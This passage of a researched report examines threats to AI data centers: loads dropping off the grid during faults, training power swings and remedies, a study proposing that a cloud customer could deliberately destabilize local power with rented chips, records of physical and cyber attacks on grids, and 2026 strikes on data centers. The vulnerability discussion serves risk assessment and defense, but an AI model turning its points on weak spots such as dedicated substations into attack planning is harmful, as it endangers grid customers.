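| Jan. 26, 2025 | Ireland | 321 | 44% of data center demand |
| Feb. 17, 2025 | Virginia | about 1,500 to 1,800 | Data centers, for more than three hours |
| May 8, 2025 | Ireland | 387 | 52% of data center demand |
| June 19, 2025 | Virginia | about 1,300 | Data centers, for 20 to 90 seconds |
| July 22, 2026 | Virginia | about 3,870 | Data centers, for up to 30 minutes |

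The Irish losses are small by American standards, but they have grown faster than Irish data center demand. Dividing each loss by the percentage of data center demand it represented gives a total demand of about 460 megawatts in January 2022 and 740 megawatts in May 2025. Total demand rose about 60 percent, while the demand lost in a fault rose more than fivefold.

Location probably explains part of this, because the first fault was in a different region from the other three. But even among those three, the loss nearly doubled while total data center demand grew by only about a quarter. The dips may also have differed in depth, and four events are too few to separate these explanations.

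Ireland's energy regulator, CRU, warns that as more demand connects without ride-through, a fault could cause uncontrollable power cuts across the system. None of the four events in the table went that far, and the warning comes from a consultation on stricter rules, but it shows that regulators of a small grid have to view these losses differently.

Texas also illustrates why grid size matters. During the eight events at the industrial site, the frequency rose as high as about 60.11 hertz, higher than in Virginia in 2026, even though the site dropped less than a fifth as much load. Texas has its own grid, which is much smaller than the one that connects the eastern states, so the same loss raises the frequency more. According to Owens, changes to the settings of the site's motor drives and internal controls later improved its ride-through.

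The Texas record provides less evidence about AI data centers. In the December 2022 event, large electronic sites accounted for only about a tenth of the lost demand. Several faults, one of them prolonged by a failed breaker, caused oil and gas facilities and some generators to disconnect too. ERCOT's slides for the NERC conference list later events at cryptocurrency mines, industrial plants and oil and gas sites, but none at an AI data center.

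Cryptocurrency mines are useful evidence because they also have many computers behind power electronics. Zahedi and colleagues cite 25 cases between late 2023 and early 2025, in Texas and the eastern states, in which mines dropped 100 to 400 megawatts. Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* reports that Texas grid operators had expected the mines to stay fully connected. But mines often have less reason than data centers to pay for backup power, so they may simply shut down when the voltage dips.

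The published figures on the Virginia and Irish data center events don't separate AI training from ordinary cloud computing. They are good evidence of how the power equipment that both use behaves, but not of whether AI sites ride through faults better or worse than other data centers.

### Protecting the servers and supporting the grid

Data center engineers set their equipment to switch to battery early because a crash can interrupt thousands of customers, while a few seconds on battery normally affect none. Savalia sums up this reasoning in Power Magazine: "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." This protects the owner, but when many data centers switch at once, utilities and power plants have to deal with the surplus power.

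PJM's engineers think the settings are too cautious. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the 2026 event that the grid had cleared the fault normally and that the data centers "should not disconnect." Savalia agrees that the result was unacceptable but doesn't think any single setting was wrong. Savalia thinks the mistake was installing thousands of protective devices without coordinating them with one another or with the utility.

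ESIG, a nonprofit that studies how to operate power grids, compares these simultaneous disconnections to the 2003 North American blackout in *Large Load Disturbance Events*. Many generators disconnected to protect themselves during that blackout, each following settings that made sense for that generator, and their combined loss helped the blackout spread. The comparison fairly describes how the problem arises, but the consequences have been very different. Data centers that disconnect leave a surplus of power, which operators can often correct by turning generators down. Savalia notes that this is harder when power plants are already running at their minimum output.

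The two goals conflict less than these events suggest. A battery can power the servers through a dip and then return the load to the grid almost immediately. Schneider's slides for the NERC conference describe a software update that lets some existing UPS models draw power from both the battery and the grid during a moderate dip. After a short, deep dip, the updated UPS returns to 90 percent of its previous grid demand within 0.3 seconds of the voltage recovering. The traditional version ramps up over about 10 seconds by default.

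A quick return can also benefit the data center. A site that stays off the grid for hours depends on its transfer switches and generators, and operators told Uptime that both often cause major power outages. The site also burns fuel it might need in a real emergency. After a short fault, the grid is often the safer source once its voltage is steady.

A quick return would not have prevented all the disconnections in 2026, because the first wave raised the voltage enough to push other sites off within about a minute. More data centers also need to stay connected during the dip itself. This is harder for owners to accept because it lets the disturbance reach further into the building.

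Savalia expects some sites to need only new settings, while others will need software from the manufacturer or design changes that take years. Some existing equipment can't ride through a fault at all. Owners also need to learn from the utility how a line's automatic switching works before they can coordinate their controls with it.

Grid operators are increasingly unwilling to rely on voluntary changes. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called the pattern "unsustainable" in September 2026, when PJM (2026) proposed making ride-through a condition of connecting to its grid.

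## Can the power swings of AI training disturb the grid?

Data centers can also disturb the grid while they stay connected. A large training job can repeatedly raise and lower a site's demand by tens of megawatts for as long as it runs. Engineers worry that these swings could damage generators or set off oscillations across a wide area. The swings are well documented, but predictions of serious harm to the public grid have so far come from modeling.

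### Why demand rises and falls together

The chips in a training job work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Each chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes. Its power use then falls while the chips exchange results, because the circuits that do most of the arithmetic are nearly idle. *EasyRider* puts this drop at about 80 percent within milliseconds for one Nvidia H100 chip. Then all the chips start computing again at once.

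Independent jobs don't add up this way. If 100,000 chips each moved up and down by 600 watts at random moments, most of the changes would cancel out, and total demand would vary by a fraction of a megawatt. If they moved together, it would vary by 60 megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a calculated swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips, which is the same sum with a tenth of the power lost on its way to them:

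100,000 × 600 watts ÷ 0.9 = 66.7 megawatts

Real swings can be smaller because training software can overlap part of the data exchange between chips with computation, and different chips reach their peaks milliseconds apart, as Ardestani, Piga and colleagues found at Meta (*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, 2026). But in most jobs, chips still spend some time waiting. Some training methods don't make the chips wait for each other, though they can produce less accurate models.

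Power also falls when a job saves a checkpoint, and further when a failure stops the whole job. These drops are less frequent than the swings within a training step but can last much longer, so they need a somewhat different remedy.

### Why a steady average isn't enough

When electricity demand rises, a generator becomes harder to turn, and the shaft connecting it to its turbine twists slightly. The shaft relaxes when demand falls. Repeated twisting can weaken the metal, much as bending a paper clip back and forth eventually breaks it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) lists turbine shafts among the parts that take a long time to replace.

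The danger is greatest when the power swings match a frequency at which the shaft naturally vibrates, because each swing then adds to the vibration. This effect, called resonance, can also occur across whole regions. Generators at one end of a long power line can speed up slightly while those at the other end slow down, so power flows back and forth between them. This motion normally dies out, but a regular disturbance can keep it going.

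Power swings at a single site can disturb the grid, as those at a faulty Florida power plant did in January 2019. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that the disturbance was about 200 megawatts at its source and that the oscillations stopped only after operators took the unit out of service. They caused no serious disruption. A one-gigawatt data center running a single training job would match the size of that disturbance if its demand varied by a fifth. The effect would also depend on the timing of the swings and the grid's ability to absorb them. A 2019 NERC study found that most of the main oscillations on North American grids die out quickly.

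The duration of the swings is another concern. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum et al., 2026), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, points out that earlier oscillations of this kind in generator shafts ended soon after operators intervened. Training swings are part of a site's normal operation, so small amounts of fatigue could build up in the shafts over months. The report presents this as a risk and doesn't cite a power plant where it has happened.

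### What engineers have measured

Choukse and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, published power readings from a large production training job on racks of H100 chips, which show the regular rise and fall that the theory predicts. Their evidence of harm is weaker. They write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing on their grids, but they cite a NERC document from 2019, before companies trained models at anything like today's scale.

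The most detailed measurement from the grid side comes from Dominion. In July 2025, after a line outage, its operators saw the power on a neighboring line swing by 10 to 15 megawatts, which set off overload alarms. They suspected that the grid had become unstable, but engineers from Dominion and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data center. Its demand had already been cycling before the outage, and the outage shifted all of the cycling onto one line (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026, *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*).

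The nearest power plant, with four generators, showed no meaningful response, because the swings had spread out over many lines and transformers before reaching it. This is reassuring, but it comes from one fairly small data center on a well-connected grid. The engineers also didn't establish what the computers were doing. In about a year of data, the site's demand shifted between several patterns, each lasting days or longer, which makes it hard for a utility to define normal demand.

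Chatterjee and colleagues attribute two other events, sometimes cited as warnings about AI, to the controls of power equipment. In October 2024, a cryptocurrency mine in Texas produced a 50-megawatt oscillation. The other oscillation appeared in a part of Dominion's grid with many data centers and lasted two hours. Mishra and colleagues (2025) report that the operators could not respond proactively and that this oscillation faded by itself.

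During the Texas event, the monitors that utilities commonly use to watch for oscillations showed a swing of 25 megawatts, while a recorder that captured the electrical waveform itself showed the true size, 50 megawatts. The monitors read low because they estimate power over a short window of time, which smooths out fast changes. Utilities may therefore have missed or underestimated other events.

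Public data is scarce as well. At a March 2026 webinar held by NASPI (2026), a forum for engineers who work with high-speed grid measurements, one attendee said very few published load profiles come from actual data centers. Researchers studying region-wide effects have to rely on models. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) simulates training loads on a model of the western North American grid and finds that the severity of the oscillations depends partly on where the data centers are. It also cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to real oscillations.

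NERC takes the risk seriously but doesn't claim to know how large it is. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds," which leave operators almost no time to react. The update doesn't say how many of these came from AI training. An earlier NERC white paper, quoted in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, called the reliability risks "not always well defined."

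In May 2026 NERC sent grid companies an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asking them to find out how quickly each data center's demand can change and whether the site will train AI models, and to install fast recorders. NERC also recommended a new study when an owner substantially changes a site's use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Companies had to reply, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the advice. Binding rules are still only proposed, and NERC and PJM made separate filings in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

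### Three ways to smooth the power

The simplest remedy is to keep idle chips working. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each chip's activity and starts extra matrix multiplications when it drops. Firefly slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wasted energy on the extra calculations and used a considerable number of ordinary processors for monitoring. A fault in the extra calculations could also crash the training job.

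Meta's version, which Ardestani and colleagues describe, is simpler and has the best evidence. It runs all the time on a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and reduces its load wherever it detects that it is delaying real work. It can add nearly 800 watts per chip, or about 66 megawatts if every chip ran only filler. In Meta's measurements, it removed the training swings and reduced speed by less than 3 percent.

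Nvidia has built a second remedy into the GB200 chip. The owner can limit how fast the chip's power rises and falls, set a minimum power level, and make the chip hold that level for a while after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested this on real chips with an artificial load, then simulated it using the power readings from the H100 job. With the minimum set at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, simulated energy use rose by 10.5 percent. For a job averaging 100 megawatts, that adds about 23,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days.

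Even at this setting, a chip's power can still vary by at least a fifth of its rating, because the minimum can't go above 90 percent and brief peaks reach 110 percent. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job whose power may vary by only 10 megawatts, a limit the chips could not meet alone. ERCOT has since proposed a 10-megawatt limit on repeated changes within five seconds. The feature also wears out with use, so the chip tracks how much of the feature's lifetime remains.

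Batteries or other storage in the racks can smooth the power draw without burning extra power. They charge when the chips are idle and discharge when the chips are computing, which also lowers the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues tested this only in simulation. *EasyRider* describes a working prototype that combines a battery with an electrical filter. When a rack's power drops by 80 percent, the power drawn from the grid falls gradually over tens of seconds.

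The drawbacks of batteries are price and space, especially for long drops in power. Covering a 100-kilowatt drop for one second takes about 0.03 kilowatt-hours, while covering it for a minute takes about 1.7. A battery large enough to cover every start and stop in training would sit mostly unused.

| Method | Best evidence | Cost in speed | Cost in energy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler software | Meta's cluster of 83,000 chips | Under 3% at Meta, under 5% for Firefly | High | The customer has to run it |
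| Limits in the chip | Tests on chips, simulation of a real job | Similar to software | 10.5% in simulation | Can't meet the strictest limits alone |
| Storage in the rack | Simulation and a prototype | Very little | Low | Expensive and bulky |

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage for the regular swings with chip limits for starts, stops and moments when the storage runs low. They also want a fast monitoring system that slows the training job if dangerous oscillations still appear, and disconnects equipment as a last resort. Disconnection needs care because a large one would leave the grid with the same kind of sudden surplus of power as a load transfer.

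Smoothing power swings can be expensive for a laboratory if it slows training. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, a 3 percent slowdown would use about 6.5 million extra chip-hours, worth $13 million at $2 each, which is almost six times the cost of the 10-hour outage. Much of the benefit of smoothing goes to the utility and its other customers, so laboratories may do too little of it unless someone requires it. But they also have a strong reason of their own to do it, since they may otherwise be unable to connect to the grid. *EasyRider* mentions recent data center projects that failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause.

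### Could someone cause harmful swings on purpose?

Ji, Pan and Xu of Zhejiang University argue in *Bit2Watt* (2026) that a cloud customer could use rented chips to disturb the local power supply without breaking into any control system. Their evidence comes from mathematical analysis, simulations, and experiments on AI chips and solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. They did not destabilize a public grid.

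The strongest results assume unfavorable conditions, in which all the chips act in unison on a small local power system that runs mostly on sources such as solar panels. The cascading failures on a larger grid occurred only in extreme simulated cases. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, is more alarming than this evidence supports, though the article calls the attack theoretical.

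The study still gives good reason to check which smoothing methods would work against a hostile customer. Filler software offers little protection if the customer controls it. The GB200's limits are more promising because the cloud company can set them from outside the customer's software, although it would have to prevent the customer from changing them. Energy storage in the rack works without the customer's cooperation, but it can run out.

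Ji, Pan and Xu call for defenses that cover the computers and the power equipment together, because routine monitoring of either alone may miss the problem. At many sites, this would mean sharing data between the cloud company, which can see what each customer is running, and the building's operator, who monitors the power.

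## How have power grids been attacked, and how much damage was done?

In the best-documented attacks on power grids in the United States and Germany, tens of thousands of customers lost power for two to five days. The largest outage that hackers have caused affected more customers but lasted only hours. Most incidents in official US statistics are much less serious, such as vandalism. For a data center, the greatest danger is losing the large transformers that supply it, because replacing them can take years.

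### The record of physical attacks

| Date | Place | Who lost power | Time to recover | Arrests or suspects | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Metcalf, California | No major blackout | 27 days of repairs | No arrests after ten years | None known |
| Dec. 2022 | Moore County, North Carolina | About 45,000 residents | Nearly five days | No charges reported | None known |
| Mar. 2024 | Grünheide, Germany | A Tesla factory, other businesses, a clinic and homes | Almost a week of lost production | Investigation open | Shutting down Tesla |
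| Sept. 2025 | Southeast Berlin | About 50,000 customers | About 60 hours | Four suspects | Opposition to militarization and capitalism |
| Jan. 2026 | Southwest Berlin | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About four days | Suspects reportedly identified | Opposition to fossil fuels and energy-hungry technology, including AI |

Attackers damaged 17 high-voltage transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, according to the HSToday article *Interdependency*. SOFREP, a military news site, puts the damage at $15 million. Backup systems prevented a major blackout. Jon Wellinghoff, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), called the attack the most significant domestic terrorist attack the grid had ever suffered, but the FBI did not link it to a terrorist organization. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the utility later added cameras, lighting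 and barriers.

The Moore County attack hurt customers far more. It damaged two substations, and authorities ruled one death during the blackout a homicide. The amount of broken equipment is therefore a poor guide to how many people lose power. A utility that can reroute power may be able to keep supplying its customers during weeks of repairs.

Two other US plots ended in arrests before anyone lost power. In February 2023, federal authorities charged two people, including the founder of a neo-Nazi group, with planning to attack the Baltimore area's electricity supply, according to Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023). In November 2024, they arrested a man with white supremacist ties over a plan to attack substations in Nashville, and HSToday reports that he was convicted. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a review from West Point's Combating Terrorism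 Center, cites a count of 13 white supremacists whom federal prosecutors charged with planning attacks on the US energy sector from 2016 to 2022.

The 2024 attack in Grünheide, just outside Berlin, is the closest parallel to an attack on a data center's power supply, because most of the known cost fell on one large customer. Heise's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage* reports that arson near Tesla's factory stopped car production for almost a week. Tesla put its losses at several hundred million euros, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), the German government's answer to parliamentary questions.

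### Two blackouts in Berlin

The first Berlin attack, on September 9, 2025, cut power to seven neighborhoods. The grid operator restored many customers by rerouting electricity through other parts of its network, and by the second evening 13,700 were still without power. Then a temporary connection failed and delayed the work (Stromnetz Berlin's *4. Update* (2025)). Officials told a committee of the city's parliament that waterworks kept running on generators but that mobile phone masts lost power, so many residents could not call for help. Power was fully restored at about 4:30 p.m. on September 11, according to the committee's minutes (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Inhaltsprotokoll* (2025)).

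Computers took longer to recover than the grid. According to FVB's *Blackout* (2025), several research institutes in the affected area reported on the morning of September 12 that all their buildings had power again and that they would start their digital systems during the day.

*Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) cites an estimate that the attack caused up to 70 million euros in damage. Police searched 17 apartments and other premises in March 2026. A year after the attack, they were still investigating four people (*Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof*, 2026).

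The second attack, on January 3, 2026, caused Berlin's longest blackout since 1945, in freezing weather. About 100,000 people lost power, as did 74 care homes (Frymark, in *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*). DW (2026) reported that the operator reconnected about 10,000 households within a day, but that 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses still had no electricity on the fourth day. A temporary repair ended the blackout on January 7.

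Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. In July 2026, Mandurino relayed a newspaper report that federal police had identified suspects, but few details were public.

Germany had another series of attacks in September 2026, when sabotage knocked out power lines near Cologne and damaged a site near a coal plant in Brandenburg. Security officials in both states said at first that they could not rule out a foreign power. Police then arrested a 48-year-old man whom they suspect of acting alone (ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026)). Federal prosecutors took over the case two days later because of its significance (Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026)).

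### Did the attackers mention AI?

The people who claimed the January 2026 attack called themselves the Volcano Group, a name that German authorities connect with arson attacks on infrastructure since 2011. In their statement, they criticized "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI and called for sabotage of data centers and the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. Transformer Magazine also reports that the group linked the attack to AI data centers.

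AI was one of the group's many grievances. The group described its main target as the fossil fuel economy, and its list of things to sabotage or destroy also included car factories, police headquarters and golf courses. It said it had deliberately chosen wealthy districts, and it apologized to poorer residents who had lost power. The attack shows that hostility to AI can contribute to an attack on the public grid, but it is weak evidence that the attackers expected to stop any AI work.

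The claim for the September 2025 attack was less specific. A letter signed by "some anarchists" named the Adlershof Technology Park as the target and denounced militarization and capitalism, according to *What we know about the suspected arson that left thousands without power* (2025). The park houses many technology companies, research institutes and firms with military links, and the letter did not single out AI or data centers. The suspect in the September 2026 attacks wrote letters presenting the sabotage as part of the fight against fossil fuels.

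Investigators can't assume such letters are genuine. Gollaleh Ahmadi, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, reminded the committee of a wave of car vandalism in December 2024. Claims of responsibility left at the scenes turned out to be fake and part of a disinformation campaign directed from abroad. Authorities consider the main January 2026 letter authentic, but the federal government said in February that investigators were still considering other perpetrators and checking tips about Russian authorship. Another letter, from people who said they belonged to the original Volcano Group, condemned the attack.

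### What the US incident counts include

*From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* cites a Department of Homeland Security figure of 163 physical attacks on the US grid in 2022, a record and 77 percent more than the year before. It notes that the total combines ordinary vandalism with sabotage by extremists.

The Energy Department's figures for the same year, which Axios published, suggest that the total is broader still:

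| Category | Incidents in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Vandalism | 80 |
| Suspicious activity | 57 |
| Physical attack | 25 |
| Sabotage | 1 |

These categories add up to 163, so the record number of "attacks" apparently includes 57 reports of suspicious activity, which can mean someone photographing equipment or flying a drone near it. Only 26 incidents, or 16 percent, were in the two most serious categories. The United States has about 55,000 substations, so even if each of the 26 had hit a different one, they would have affected fewer than one in 2,000 that year.

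The figures come from electric companies, which must report emergencies and disturbances. The department doesn't track how many reports lead to prosecution, so the counts can't show how often investigators found a culprit or motive.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. In the western grid, which covers the western states and parts of Canada and Mexico, companies reported 107 physical security incidents in 2023 and 220 in 2024, including theft, trespassing, assaults and gunfire damage. *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), published by WECC, the body that oversees the grid's reliability, attributes most of the increase to one company that reported many more minor incidents.

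A better measure of danger is how often an incident affects the grid. NERC's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) collects the industry's security reports and grades physical incidents from zero to three. It has more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, according to its testimony to Congress, *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Ball, 2025). In 2024, the vast majority of incidents were level one, meaning crimes with no effect on the grid, and far fewer than 1 percent were level three.

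### Why large transformers are slow to replace

Utilities are good at repairing storm damage because storms mostly break power lines and the small transformers on poles. They keep these parts in stock and can install them within days. The Berlin repairs were similar, since crews mainly had to repair lines and cables.

A large substation transformer is much harder to replace. Manufacturers usually build each one to order for a particular voltage, capacity and site. The work requires special steel for the core, long copper windings and careful drying of the insulation, and few factories can do it. A finished transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, so moving it may require special vehicles and a route with strong enough bridges.

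Waits for high-voltage transformers and gas turbines can be as long as two to five years, according to HSToday, which cites the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. A typical transformer may arrive sooner, because this is an upper range that combines both kinds of equipment. Still, the range is consistent with the sharp rise in average lead times since 2021.

Repairs can be much faster than buying new equipment. At Metcalf, attackers damaged 17 transformers, and crews finished repairs in 27 days. A utility may have a spare or borrow one, but it has to match the site's voltage and fit its connections. The long waits for new transformers therefore matter most when a damaged one is beyond repair and nobody nearby has a suitable spare.

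### What cyberattacks have done

Hackers have caused shorter outages. In December 2015, they cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Operators restored power quickly because the attacks left most of the heavy electrical equipment intact.

Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes both outages to a group it calls Electrum. Dragos has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells security services to utilities, but it also investigates these attacks directly. It reports that in late December 2025 the same group carried out the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered power sources such as wind and solar farms, hitting energy sites in Poland. The attack did not cause a blackout.

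In July 2026, Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*. Customers don't necessarily lose power when one plant stops, since others can increase their output. The newsletter also says the US cybersecurity agency warned in August that hackers were using AI-generated code against control equipment at energy and water facilities.

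One rough way to compare these cyberattacks with physical attacks is to multiply the number of customers who lost power by the length of the outage. The 2015 attack in Ukraine comes to at most 56,000 customer-days. The January 2026 arson attack on one part of Berlin comes to more than 77,000, even counting only the customers who still had no power on the fourth day and only their first three days without it. By this measure, the Berlin attack did more harm than the largest blackout hackers have caused.

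### Could a cyberattack cause $100 billion in damage?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a cyberattack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

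Comparison with the 2015 outage in Ukraine gives a similar result. A seven-day blackout affecting 100 million people is 700 million person-days, about 12,500 times the 56,000 customer-days in Ukraine. One customer is often a household, so counting people in both cases would reduce the ratio to perhaps 5,000, which is still close to GovAI's estimate.

GovAI considers two ways an attacker might cause so much harm: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a blackout that spreads and then preventing recovery. It finds that no single technical problem stops attackers. The main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack but are unlikely to try outside a war, because they fear retaliation or escalation.

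GovAI concludes that AI companies should not use the $100 billion scenario to decide when to adopt expensive safeguards against grid attacks specifically. Any AI system that let less skilled attackers do this much damage would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere first. GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and thinks they may be a more useful warning level for companies. If damage rose in proportion to the number of people affected, $10 billion would mean 10 million people without power for a week, which is still about a thousand times worse than the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

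This reasoning makes a persuasive case that the scenario is far from any recorded attack, but the record reflects what attackers chose to do as well as what they could do. If a state has prepared an attack and is saving it for a war, the attack has caused no outage and does not appear in the record. The gap between the scenario and past attacks is therefore better evidence about the abilities of criminals and activists than about those of the strongest governments.

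AI could also weaken the obstacle GovAI considers most important, which is that coordinating work on hundreds of targets has so far required a large, skilled organization. Large teams of AI agents might do more of that work, even if they never discover a new way to damage equipment. It is unclear how much this would help, since an attacker would still need to access many different systems and avoid detection for a long time.

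The dollar estimate also depends on who loses power. Spread over 700 million person-days, $100 billion is about $143 per person per day. Losses can be far more concentrated, as Tesla's were in 2024. A blackout in a region with many expensive factories or data centers could cause the same damage while affecting fewer people.

### Would backup power be enough?

Backup power would have covered some of these outages but not all. If every generator worked, a data center with 96 hours of diesel, the longest supply that Latitude Media reported, could have run through the 60-hour Berlin blackout. It would have been nearly or completely out of fuel by the time the last customers got power back in the January 2026 outage, and the Moore County outage could have outlasted its fuel by almost a day. A site with 50 hours of fuel would have needed deliveries in all three outages.

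Those deliveries would have to compete with more urgent needs. During the January blackout, Germany's federal disaster relief agency and the army organized fuel for emergency generators. The agency deployed 22 large generators, many of them for hospitals, care homes and emergency shelters. An AI company could not expect the same priority and would need its own fuel contracts.

The amount of fuel is also a problem for very large sites. Diesel generators use roughly 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so a site drawing one gigawatt would burn about 6.5 million liters a day. That would fill more than 200 tanker trucks with a capacity of 30,000 liters each. A company might manage these deliveries for a few days, but probably not for months.

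Any of these blackouts would immediately stop a training site without backup power, but if the site had a recent checkpoint, its main loss would be a few days of computing time.

Losing a dedicated substation would be much worse. Very large campuses often receive their power through a substation that serves only them, so restoring the surrounding grid might not restore power to the campus. If the substation's transformers were beyond repair and no suitable spares were available, replacing them could take years, far longer than the few days that stored fuel would last. None of the attacks described here cut off a data center in this way. HSToday rates the likelihood of a physical attack on utility equipment that affects data centers as medium, but the rating is only an example for security planners, not a calculated probability.

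An attack might also disable only some of a substation's transformers, since large substations usually have several. The site could then run fewer chips until the damaged ones were repaired or replaced. Companies that generate their own electricity would be less exposed to the loss of a grid connection, though they would still depend on their own transformers. For everyone else, the length of the outage could depend on whether the utility has a compatible spare transformer, which a laboratory can ask about before it signs a lease.

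## What happened when data centers themselves were attacked?

In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers. Some services returned within days, but Amazon's sites in the Gulf stayed mostly offline for months, and some customers without copies elsewhere permanently lost their data. The data centers that were hit mainly provided ordinary cloud services, and none was reported to have trained a frontier model. The strikes are still the best evidence of what happens when an attacker damages a data center itself and not just its power supply.

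| Date (2026) | Attacker | Sites | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early March | Iran | Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Mostly offline six months later, some data lost |
| From September | Russia | Data centers of at least eight companies in Ukraine | Some complete shutdowns |
| October 8 to 11 | Ukraine | Three Yandex sites in Russia | Outages in several countries, some data lost |
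| October 14 | Ukraine | A Sberbank site in Russia | No disruption, according to the bank |

### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Iran used drones to target American data centers in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a facility in Bahrain by striking nearby. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

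The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted power to the equipment. In some places, putting out the fires also caused water damage. Backup generators may be little help after such an attack, because a site can have plenty of fuel and still be unable to get power to its servers.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. Customers can keep copies in several zones so that an accident in one doesn't stop their work. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes this to another drone attack.

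On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's next update on Bahrain will come in early 2027, almost a year after the first strike.

Using several zones protects a customer only if the zones fail independently. A war can damage all the zones in a region, which is a common-cause failure. AWS acknowledged that the damage was more than its multi-zone services could withstand. A customer who had kept copies in two Bahrain zones and nowhere else could have lost both.

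Copies farther away worked much better. AWS said, without giving a figure, that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Copying worked only where enough equipment had survived. The South Korean civil servants whose shared drive burned in Daejeon had no remote copies.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September, claiming that they supported Ukraine's armed forces. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russia had damaged at least six by the end of the month and that some had to shut down completely. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* gives a slightly later count of at least eight companies whose data centers Russia had damaged or destroyed. Russia's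 Defense Ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox."

One attack, on September 23, disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russian strikes that month also hit major telecommunications companies' equipment, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption came from the data centers. Ukrainian officials said they were moving equipment underground, transferring data to the cloud and relocating some infrastructure abroad.

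### Three strikes on Yandex in four days

Yandex is one of Russia's largest internet companies. Besides a search engine, it runs taxi, delivery, payment and email services and rents computers to other businesses. It has five or six data centers, depending on the report.

On October 8, Ukrainian drones started a fire at Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and the site shut down. Nobody was injured. Yandex moved work to its other data centers but warned cloud customers that they might have trouble creating new resources. The monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to around 70 percent of normal. More services failed during the day, and Meduza suggests that redistributing the work may have contributed.

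The next morning, a strike disabled several modules of a Yandex site in the Kaluga region. Yandex had previously called the site its most powerful data center in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). The company said it was very difficult to estimate when the equipment would work again, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). On October 11, a third attack forced Yandex to suspend operations at a site in Vladimir (Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026)).

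Many companies prepare to lose one data center by keeping spare capacity in the others. Yandex seems to have done so, since it could move work after the first strike. But over the next three days, while still recovering from that strike, it lost all of a second site and part of a third.

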